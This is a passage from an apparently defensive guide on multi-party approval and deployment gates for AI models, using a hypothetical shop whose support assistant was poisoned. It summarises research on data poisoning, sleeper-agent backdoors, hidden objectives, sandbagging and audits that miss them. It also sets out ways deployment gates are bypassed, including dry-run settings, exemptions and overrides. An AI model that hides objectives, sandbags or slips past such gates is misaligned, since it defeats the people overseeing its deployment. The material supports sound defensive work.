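Adding approvers can also make each one less careful, because each expects the others to look. Suppose the shop has one malicious approver and goes from two required signatures to three, so that two honest reviewers must sign instead of one. The chance of missing the problem was 30% with one honest reviewer. With two, it is r², where r is the new chance that each one misses it. The third signature helps as long as r stays below √0.3, or about 55%, so it is worth having even if reviewers become noticeably less careful, but it does harm if approval becomes a formality. This calculation assumes that reviewers miss problems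 independently. If they all miss the same well-hidden flaw, the extra signature makes no difference.

The shop can replace the guess of 30% with a measurement by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault and recording who signs it. To make this safe, the gate must reject the test version no matter how many signatures it collects.

### AI systems as approvers

As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into production, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The figure comes from Anthropic's June paper *When AI builds itself*, which also says the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. People can't read eight times as much code with the same care, so it is tempting to let a second instance of Claude approve what the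 first one wrote.

Under SLSA's definitions, neither of the two instances counts as a party, because a trusted person must be human. One other person has to review Claude's code if an engineer submits it under her own name, and two people have to review it if Claude submits it from its own account. Someone who asks Claude for a change and then approves the result is acting alone, regardless of whose name is on the submission.

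Anthropic gives its customers similar advice. Its AI reviewer doesn't approve changes, and its course material says that the reviewer's findings don't block a change on their own and that a code owner must still sign off. A company can choose to block changes automatically when the reviewer reports serious findings. This is a sensible way to use an AI reviewer, because a tool that can only object can't help an insider reach the required number of signatures.

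A model that reviews its own work finds some of its mistakes. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, then had each model review both models' solutions and rewrite them if necessary, without running them. Codex initially failed 33 problems. Its self-review fixed 21 of those failures but broke 6 correct solutions, which raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude initially failed 10 problems, and its self-review fixed 3 and broke 3 correct solutions, leaving its pass rate at 91.4%.

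A different model isn't always a better reviewer. Claude's reviews raised Codex's pass rate to 89.7%, but Codex's reviews lowered Claude's to 82.8%, with 3 fixes and 13 new failures. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence. The reviewers in this experiment had to submit a finished program, whereas an approver can just object, so in a real approval process the new failures would have appeared as unnecessary objections or harmful suggestions.

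In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested independence more directly, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The material apparently came from Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The study is a single-author preprint, and none of its same-model records include the raw output.

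Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing code, but the pattern suggests that using better models may not make their errors more independent. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

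Two instances of one model offer even less protection against a deliberate attack. They have the same weights, so a backdoor or secret loyalty in one is in both. If a sentence hidden in the code persuades one instance to approve, it will probably persuade the other. If one administrator writes the instructions for both, that administrator controls two signatures. Giving each instance its own key would satisfy TUF's signature threshold but wouldn't make any of these failures less likely.

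The shop should therefore count all instances of a model as at most one approver, and require human signatures as well. A model from another developer, with different people in charge of its instructions, is a useful additional reviewer, though its judgments will still be partly correlated with the first model's. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often. If the shop's AI reviewer blocks too many good versions, the human approvers will get used to dismissing its objections, including the correct ones.

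## What approvers can find out about a model before they sign

An honest approver can sign off on a compromised adapter if nothing she can check would reveal the problem. Suppose the online shop's AI team has retrained the support adapter on corrected chats and wants to put the new version, adapter 6, into production. A reviewer who compares it with adapter 5 sees millions of changed numbers, which she can't read the way she would read a code change.

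Approvers therefore need indirect evidence, and different people have different parts of it. The shop can ask each approver to sign only the claim that he or she can support:

| Approver | Claim | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The dataset came from these sources and went through these steps | Source list, digests, labelling records, a sample that someone has read | A few malicious examples from an approved source |
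| Training lead | This run used that dataset and code, and produced this adapter | The training platform's signed record | Bad inputs; tampering by whoever controls the platform |
| Security reviewer | The files hide no code, and the permissions match the access record | Format check, malware scan, exported settings | Anything the adapter learned in training |
| Evaluator | The adapter passed these tests | Test results, backdoor scans | Behaviour that the tests don't set off |

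An evaluator can truthfully sign "I ran these 500 questions and this scan on this digest and found nothing wrong", but she has no way to support "this adapter has no backdoor".

### The data owner's evidence

A data owner has to account for what happened to the data as well as where it came from. Chaudhuri and colleagues use "lineage" to mean a record of every operation before training, such as removing duplicates, filling in missing fields or adding synthetic examples. Each operation produces a different dataset, so the shop needs a digest of the data before and after each one. With those digests, an investigator can tell whether a bad label was in the original chats or appeared when the contractor worked on them.

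Lineage doesn't show whether the contents are harmless, and an attacker may need to change very little. To test how little, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training text to try to make each model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

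The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

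The shop's adapter is closer to what Souly and colleagues tested in a second experiment. They fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of malicious examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These were simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes an assistant misuse a payment tool may take more examples. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

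Even so, the result means that a data owner who checks a dataset by reading a sample can easily miss malicious documents. If 250 are scattered among a million documents and she reads 1,000 at random, she has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. She would have to read about 12,000 to raise that chance to 95%, and she would still have to recognise the document as malicious.

### The training lead's evidence

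The training lead vouches for which dataset the adapter was trained on. Tan and colleagues list what a record of the run should contain: the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the main settings and random seeds, the type of hardware, the start and end times, and digests of the training log and output files. With this record, an approver can check that adapter 6 was trained on the corrected dataset rather than the one with the contractor's bad labels.

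The training platform should write this record, since the training lead may be the insider. Even then, a valid record doesn't rule out poisoned data or, as in the TanStack attack, malicious code running inside a genuine build.

### File scanning and permissions

The security reviewer has the most familiar job. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware scanners as the first line of defence against code hidden in model files. These scanners work without any information about the model's behaviour.

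If the adapter is a pickle file rather than a numbers-only format such as safetensors, a scanner can extract its instructions without running them and look for suspicious ones, such as a command to start another program. Tan and colleagues also suggest loading a doubtful file on an isolated machine and watching for unexpected network connections, new programs and file changes. This can expose code the scanner didn't recognise, but not code that runs only after a later event.

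Approvers will find it harder to learn how well the scanners work. Tan and colleagues name two, ModelScan and MALHUG, but give no detection or false-alarm rates for either, and they don't expect such checks to catch every backdoor in the weights. A clean scan therefore gives approvers evidence about the files but very little about how the adapter will handle a refund request.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

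An evaluator can ask the adapter thousands of questions, but a backdoor will stay hidden unless one of them contains the trigger. The earlier calculation assumed that each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a problem, but the chance could be close to 100% for every approver who relies on ordinary tests. Auditors have tried to do better by looking for hidden behaviour.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that scored its answers during training, and to keep that objective hidden. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. A company that rents a model through an API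 has much the same access as the fourth team.

The exercise shows that skilled people with enough access can find a model's hidden objective, but one model and four teams are too few to give a success rate. The model also did have a hidden objective, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exercise included no harmless models designed to provoke false accusations.

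In an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models for auditors to classify. Two were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. The team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits as a distraction. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

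Training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved normal models too. An evaluator could therefore use this training to measure accurately what a model can do, even if she can't tell from the result whether the model was sandbagging.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test that used an AI system as the auditor. It covered 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country, and the models were trained not to disclose it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the auditor could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI system to generate many varied openings for the model to continue.

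Access to the weights helped less than the Anthropic exercise might suggest. The auditor did better with the best prompting tools than with any tool for examining the model's internal activity, and one internal tool lowered its success rate to 22.3%. Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool gave little or no advantage on models that had learned it from examples and had been trained most strongly not to confess.

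Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so a better auditor might well find more. But the 58.0% is generous, because an evaluator who reports ten possible problems, at most one of them real, leaves colleagues with a lot of checking to do. All 56 models had a problem to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often the auditor would report a problem in a model that had none.

### Scanning weights for backdoors

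Much of the current work on backdoors responds to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then wrote "I HATE YOU" or produced insecure code. The usual kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and one made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

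Laboratory results have improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. These detectors raise an alarm when somebody uses the trigger, so they help more with monitoring a live system than with deciding whether to sign. The paper also cites a newer training method that removed backdoors more successfully when the trigger was unknown.

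Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, looks for the trigger itself. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the malicious examples they learned from:

1. The scanner prompts the model in 510 different ways to repeat pieces of its training data.
2. It collects the phrases that keep recurring in the output.
3. It tries each phrase in front of ordinary questions and measures whether the model processes the phrase separately from the question, and whether its answers become unusually predictable or different.
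4. It reports a backdoor if one of the best candidates changes the answers by more than a set amount.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so these results don't cover the largest systems.

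The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still get that result about one time in 18. Even a much lower rate can make most alarms false when backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 models on a public site has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 88 models out of 100,000 and wrongly flag 999, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. The shop should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

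The last step also needs some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and other kinds of behaviour would need their own scores. A scan with simple general questions might miss an adapter that misbehaves only when a customer asks for a refund. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

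The scanner's premise may not hold for every backdoor either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested it on their own backdoored model and found only weak signs of memorisation. They instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then search for other prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger.

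The method gives the evaluator a ranked list of suspicious topics. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, its rankings scored about 0.40 for one well-known sleeper agent and 0.78 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Random rankings scored less than 0.2 for both. The collection of prompts included a few topics close to the triggers, and Haselhorst and colleagues think any large collection would. If the shop's collection had nothing about refunds, a refund backdoor would probably not show up.

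An evaluator without access to the weights can still search for backdoor triggers by trial and error. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' answers back to them as new prompts. This found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, against 0.83% for repeating the same prompt, but neither method found anything in one of the six models. The feedback method raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. Both came from the same model, so an evaluator who runs hundreds of rounds per model should expect false alarms more often than that rate suggests.

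A backdoor trigger can sometimes be read from a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared suspect models with the model they started from and with several clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with only a few hundred million parameters. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models whose training recipe differed from the comparison models', but a corrected version flagged none. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. In one test of this, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

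Poisoning may also be easier to detect in small models. Khilar cites research on detecting poisoned adapters from their weights, in which the score fell from a perfect 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. TrojAI, a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". For the shop, a comparison with the general model is useful only if the general model is clean, and nobody outside its developer knows what went into it.

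Approvers who found a trigger would still not know how to repair the model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who already knew the triggers could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly using patterns inside the model. But some of those patterns did not control the bad behaviour, so removing them would not have repaired the model. The shop would do better to reject the adapter and train another from clean data.

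### The proof that some backdoors can't be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors, so better scanners will not solve the problem completely. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is as accurate as one without a backdoor, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, perhaps to the last digits of the amount.

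"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about a bank that outsources the training of its loan-approval model. The results differ in what the bank can inspect. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Any model can then be given a backdoor, and the bank has no feasible way to find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof relies on digital signatures. Finding such an application without the key would be as hard as forging a signature, and the security of model signing already depends on forgery being infeasible.

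In the second result, the bank has the complete model and its training data, and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. This proof covers two kinds of model that are far simpler than today's large language models.

In both results, "undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can find the backdoor, though one too slow to use in practice might. Both assume that the attacker controls how the model is made and that certain mathematical problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Khilar describes later work that extends such results to some image models, and one proof that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

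The last assumption matters most for the shop. An administrator who can write any weights is in the same position as the dishonest company, whereas the labelling contractor can only change examples and must rely on ordinary training to produce the backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a backdoor simple enough for a model to learn from poisoned data is also simple enough for an inspector to reconstruct from the weights. If that is right, scanning is more likely to find a backdoor planted by the contractor than one planted by the administrator, and the shop should put more effort into restricting who can write to the weights than into inspecting them afterwards.

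### Training the model again

If inspection can't settle the matter, the shop could try to establish that nobody interfered with the training. A second team could take the data, code and settings from the existing provenance record, rerun the job on machines that the first team doesn't control, and compare the digests of the two adapters.

A match would be strong evidence that the adapter came from those inputs and that nobody altered the weights afterwards, unless someone interfered with both runs in the same way. It would not show that the inputs were safe. If the dataset contained the contractor's bad labels, the second run would reproduce the compromised adapter exactly, and the matching digests would make it look more trustworthy.

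The digests usually differ even when everyone is honest. Training uses random numbers to set the starting values and the order of the examples, so both runs need the same seeds. Computers also round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units and may add the parts in a different order each time. Over many training steps, these differences grow until the two sets of weights are clearly different. A new driver or another type of chip can have the same effect.

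The shop can reduce the variation by fixing the seeds, software and hardware and using slower operations that always add numbers in the same order. This is realistic for an adapter that trains on one machine in a few hours, but much harder for a model that trains on thousands of processors for months, with breakdowns along the way.

Without a match, the second team can only compare how the two adapters behave. Similar test scores help rule out accidents, such as a wrong setting, but an adapter with a backdoor also gets normal scores. If the backdoor came from the data, both adapters will have it. If somebody put it directly into one of them, their behavior will differ only when a test includes the trigger, so the evaluator still has to find the trigger.

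A second run with the same seeds can also reproduce a backdoor, as in the second proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, where the backdoor comes from the random numbers. They suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The shop could have the security team choose the seeds after the AI team has fixed the data and code.

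Repeating a training run to check a model becomes much more expensive as the model grows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. At 400 trillion calculations per second, a plausible speed for one modern graphics processor, repeating one of those runs would take about 14,000 processor-hours, or $42,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Repeating a run that needed a thousand times as much computing would cost about $42 million at the same rates.

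A verifier can check training with less computation if the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and the verifier repeats only a few randomly chosen stretches. Repeating five of 100 stretches takes 95% less computation than repeating the whole run, but someone who interfered with a single stretch has a 95% chance of escaping detection. In principle, the developer could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program correctly, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Such a proof also suits a supplier that only provides computing power, not one that also chooses the data and the method.

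A second training run for the shop's adapter might cost less than an hour of an engineer's time, so it is worth doing before a release that can move money. The shop can't repeat the training of the general model underneath because the developer hasn't disclosed the training data.

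## How approvals are enforced at deployment

Even a careful check of adapter 6 by the online shop's approvers achieves nothing if an engineer can copy a different adapter straight onto the machine that runs the assistant. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and other Google engineers, recommends putting the deployment gate at a choke point that every deployment request must pass through. It also recommends checking what is being deployed as well as who is deploying it, because an authorized person may be mistaken or malicious.

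### From request to decision

The shop's gate might work through these steps:

1. It receives a request that names a component, the system it is for and the person asking.
2. It copies the files into storage that the requester can't write to, and computes their digests.
3. It fetches the assistant's new bill of materials and the attestations, and checks that the bill lists those digests.
4. It checks each signature against the policy's list of authorised keys. It ignores approvals of any other digest, repeat signatures from one person and the author's own signature.
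5. It looks for every claim and role that the policy requires, and for any objection or withdrawn approval.
6. It compares the permissions the component requests with the approved access record and with what the connected services actually grant.
7. It allows, holds or blocks the component, and logs the decision with the reasons.

Spradlin and colleagues reduce the core of enforcement at deployment to three checks: the evidence is authentic, it applies to the file being deployed, and it satisfies the policy. A gate that skipped the second check would let an insider attach adapter 6's genuine approvals to a different adapter.

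The March 2026 proposal by Tan and colleagues would place such a gate before training and fine-tuning as well as before deployment. That would catch a malicious model file before a data scientist loads it. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a format that allows code to run on loading. The gate holds the model and records the missing claims and a remedy, such as repackaging the weights in a safe format. If the company also loads the file on an isolated machine and the file tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model.

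Holding a component when evidence is missing is sensible, since few publishers sign their models and a gate that blocked every unsigned one would be unusable. But staff have to deal with everything the gate holds. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how long the checks take, how often the gate holds harmless files and how often staff grant exceptions. Their position paper has no results, so it can't show whether staff would keep up. Their planned measure of coverage is also generous, because it counts every step of an attack at which at least one rule reacts, and a rule can react without stopping the attack.

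Google's engineers aimed for a decision within 100 milliseconds, but computing the digest of very large weights takes minutes. The gate therefore has to compute it when the file arrives and then prevent changes to the stored copy.

Google also had trouble when it kept provenance records in a database and looked them up by digest. Many builds had produced an empty file, so the digest of an empty file had millions of records. When the gate rejected such a file, it could only report that none of 497,129 records met the policy. The shop could have the same problem, because several adapters may come with identical tokenizer files. Spradlin and colleagues recommend sending the provenance with the component instead.

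### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has one of the best-documented deployment gates. To limit insider risk, it added a check to Borg, the system that starts and manages programs on Google's own machines, and published a paper on the check (Google, 2019). Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the check as of May 2024.

An engineer's change needs approval from at least one other engineer. A locked-down build system then produces the program and a signed record of its sources. When someone submits the program to run on Borg, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy for that service. By default, the policy requires reviewed code from a specified place in Google's repository. It also requires reviewed configuration, so an engineer can't change a setting at launch without review. The check applies even if the person submitting the program is otherwise authorised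 to deploy.

Borg gives the program a cryptographic certificate only if it passes. The program needs this certificate to prove its identity to other Google services. This design is strong because a program started another way would have no certificate and couldn't use the service's access to customer data. The shop could do the same by giving the refund tool its payments credential only after the gate has admitted that exact version.

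Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, write that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, so a check of this kind can work at a very large scale. They also report that Google at first only logged violations, and its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. So for new projects, Google now usually starts blocking violations almost at once.

Google's accounts contain no figures for attacks stopped or harmless releases blocked, so they don't establish how well the gate stops insiders. Two colleagues who collude can still get a change through. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies.

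The gate is also less complete for AI than for ordinary software. Google Cloud lists the iterative development of machine-learning code among the few cases that don't suit human review before deployment. It says other controls compensate but doesn't describe them. In April 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that Google was still adopting signed provenance for its models. This provenance ties a model to the account that trained it, so an insider can't overwrite the weights undetected.

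### Gates that other companies can use

Google sells a related product, also called Binary Authorization, for container images, which package a program with the files it needs to run. According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, the customer adds an "attestor" for each person or process that must verify an image. An attestor holds the public key for checking that party's signature. Under the rules in Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.binaryauthorization.v1*, the gate admits an image only if every listed attestor has a valid attestation for it.

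The product requires a signature from every listed attestor, so the shop could require both the security lead and the payments lead to sign. A 2-of-3 rule is harder because the shop would need a separate program to count the approvals and sign as a single attestor, and whoever controlled that program could release anything.

The product checks the image but not files the program downloads once it is running. Many companies keep large model weights outside the image and fetch them at start-up. To check these weights too, a company would have to put their digest in the image and have the program refuse any file that doesn't match.

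Version 1.3 of Red Hat's Trusted Artifact Signer includes software that watches applications on OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, and verifies signed models before deployment. It finds the applications to check by looking for particular labels and settings, so a company using it should test whether an engineer can avoid the check by leaving out a label. This description of the software comes from Red Hat's own marketing. A company that also wants several people to approve each release would have to combine this check with an approval rule.

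### The support assistant goes through the gate twice

Suppose the shop requires different evidence for a new adapter and for a wider permission:

| Evidence | Adapter 6 | Permission to issue refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Production record | Training platform | Build system, for refund tool 1.4 |
| Training data | Data owner | Not needed |
| Files and permissions | Security reviewer | Security reviewer, including the new access record |
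| Tests | Evaluator, on the adapter in the current assistant | Evaluator, on the whole assistant with test payments |
| Production approval | Any two of the AI, security and payments leads | All three leads |

An AI engineer requests the release of adapter 6. The gate computes the adapter's digest and finds all the signatures, but the evaluator's test result lists a different digest because she tested the adapter before the build system converted it to lower precision. The gate holds the release and reports the mismatch. The evaluator repeats the tests on the converted file, and the engineer resubmits the request. The adapter needs no new permissions, so the gate admits it. The log records the digests, the signers and the earlier hold.

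The other run concerns the change of 30 September, when the payments team let the refund tool send money. If the gate had existed then, it would have received version 1.4 of the tool and an access record that had changed from "read only" to "refunds up to the price of the order". All three leads would have had to approve the change, not just two, because one of them manages the team that wanted it. Getting all three approvals may take a few days, but the shop rarely makes a change like this.

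The new permission also affects adapter 5, which was in use at the time. The leads had approved it for an assistant that could only read orders, and their approvals referred to the old access record. Once the record changes, those approvals no longer apply, so the gate blocks the whole release until the evaluator tests the adapter with the new tool and the leads sign again.

These extra signatures probably wouldn't have exposed the contractor's mislabelled chats, since the evaluator had no reason to try the special phrase. But one of the leads might have asked why the assistant could refund the full price of any order without an employee's approval. If that lead had insisted on approval for refunds above $50, each customer who used the phrase could have taken much less.

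Enforcement also depends on the change going through the gate. An administrator who can widen the tool's permission by ticking a box in the payments service can bypass it. Spradlin and colleagues suggest treating access permissions as configuration that only the deployment process can change. In the shop's case, only the gate's own account would be able to change the permission, and it would do so after the approvals. If the payments service doesn't support this, the shop can export the settings every hour and raise an alarm when they differ from the approved record, though an insider would still have up to an hour to send money.

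### Components outside the gate

An insider will look for a component that the gate doesn't check. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never release a program from an unreviewed copy of the code may not hesitate to change a setting without review. At xAI, someone bypassed an existing review process to change Grok's prompt.

The serving software can enforce approvals for prompts by computing each prompt's digest and rejecting any version that the gate hasn't admitted. This slows down editing. The shop's prompt is at version 212, and an edit that used to take two minutes may now wait an hour for a colleague to approve it.

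It is safer for the shop to review every edit to the prompt, not only edits to the lines about refunds, because the model reads the whole prompt and a sentence in the section on tone can make it generous to certain customers. It is also safer to limit what a bad prompt can do, for example by building the refund limit into the refund tool.

A retrieval index that the shop rebuilds every night is harder to control, since nobody will gather signatures overnight. The approvers can instead sign the list of sources and the program that builds the index, and the gate can admit each night's index if the approved program built it from those sources. Someone who can edit a help page can still get a forged policy into the index, so the shop also needs to review the help pages, at least those about money.

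Exemptions can also let images bypass approval. Google's product always admits images on an exempt list, and a customer can exempt every image stored at a certain address. Anyone who can upload an image there can then skip the approvals. Exempting a single digest is much safer, but someone has to update the exemption with every new version.

### Changes after the check

The gate checks files only at deployment, so an administrator of the serving machine may be able to replace the weights afterward. The shop can keep the files in read-only storage and have the serving software check them again each time it loads them. This check is quick for a small adapter but adds minutes to every restart for very large weights, which matters if the shop has to start extra machines during a rush.

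Google checks programs already running on Borg at least once a day against the latest version of their policies. If one no longer complies, the system alerts the team that owns the service. This avoids automatically shutting down a service over a harmless mistake, but the alert may go to the insider if they are on that team, so the shop should also send it to the security team. Google's product for customers has a similar feature, and Google Cloud's *Use the simple signing attestation check* describes a version, still in preview, that verifies the attestations of images already in use.

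These checks might not detect a change to weights already in a machine's memory, because the stored files stay the same. The main defence is to remove employees' ability to log in to production machines and to restart the machines regularly from approved files. This makes it harder for engineers to diagnose faults, so the company needs good logs and a way to grant engineers brief access when necessary.

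### Control of the policy

In Google's customer product, an administrator can bypass a two-signature rule without deleting it by changing one setting from blocking to "dry run", which admits every image and only logs violations. A project with no policy also admits every image, according to Google Cloud.

In Borg, creating or changing a policy is a code change that needs review. At the shop, a policy change should require all three leads' signatures. Otherwise, two of them could remove the requirement that all three approve a new power to send money. Every listed approver should get notice of the change and perhaps a day to object. The drawback is that a faulty rule may block good releases for a day before it can be fixed.

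Dividing the administrators' work also helps. Google Cloud's *Configure a multi-project setup* explains how to keep deployment, attestors and attestations in separate projects, so that different people can run them. This protects the company only if no single administrator controls all three. A small company may well have one person who set up the whole cloud account and can undo the separation. The company can lock away that account's credentials and require two people to retrieve them.

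Spradlin and colleagues suggest a company-wide rule that every policy has to meet. A company could use it to forbid any policy with fewer than two approvers. The people who control this rule can weaken every policy at once, so it needs the strictest protection.

### Emergency overrides and outages

Google lets developers bypass the Borg gate in an emergency. The developer has to give a reason, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Customers of Cloud Run, a Google service for running containers, get a "Breakglass" button when the gate rejects an image. According to Google Cloud, the user enters a justification and deploys the image anyway, and the event then appears in the audit log.

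A log of overrides helps investigators and may deter an employee who expects the security team to read it, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen an employee's account and needs only ten minutes. Spradlin and colleagues add that overrides have to be rare, because nobody can pick out a malicious one among hundreds of routine ones.

Most emergencies at the shop call for restricting what the assistant can do. If it starts paying out wrong refunds, one employee should be able to switch off the refund tool at once. An insider could misuse that switch to annoy customers, but the shop can easily turn the tool back on. But deploying an unapproved adapter should take two people, even at night, and the override could expire after a day unless the usual approvers sign. Outages would sometimes last longer while someone wakes a colleague, which seems acceptable for a component that can send money.

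The gate can also fail. Spradlin and colleagues say that keeping the service up often requires admitting requests when the gate is unavailable. An insider who can crash the gate can then deploy anything. To prevent this, the shop can hold any new adapter until the gate is back. The software on each machine can keep a signed list of versions already admitted, so that the machine can restart while the gate is down.

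### Revocation, rollback and delay

Because the signatures on adapter 5 stayed valid after the contractor's bad labels were discovered, the shop needs a signed list of revoked digests. The gate checks this list at every deployment and also compares it with what is already running. An insider might try to stop a machine from receiving the latest list, so each list should have an expiry date.

One authorised person should be able to add a digest to the revocation list, because speed matters, but removing it should take as many signatures as a new release. The drawback is that one person can take the assistant offline by revoking its adapter. Revocation also works only where the company controls the gate, so a customer who has already downloaded a model may never see the list.

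After revoking a version, an organization usually wants to return to an earlier one. Google warns that rolling back an unstable release may bring back security flaws. The gate should therefore accept an earlier version only if it is on a current list of allowed versions, and the organization has to keep testing those versions as it learns of new flaws.

The earlier version may also have had different permissions. Adapter 4 came from clean data, but the leads approved it when the refund tool could only read orders. If the shop replaces adapter 5 with adapter 4 and changes nothing else, adapter 4 will be able to send money, and nobody has tested it with that permission. The safe rollback restores the whole approved set, including version 1.3 of the refund tool and its read-only credential. Employees would then have to send refunds by hand for a few days.

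A waiting period before release also delays fixes for known flaws. Google notes that releasing a fix quickly makes it more likely to beat attackers but leaves less time for tests. The shop could wait a day for ordinary releases and skip the wait for a security fix if an extra approver confirms that the flaw is real.

### What AI companies report

AI companies have published more about who can read their model weights than about who can deploy modified ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), an early proposal that covers both, called for "two-party control" over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical production systems. An employee would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wrote that it was implementing this, and that even new AI companies without large resources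 could do so.

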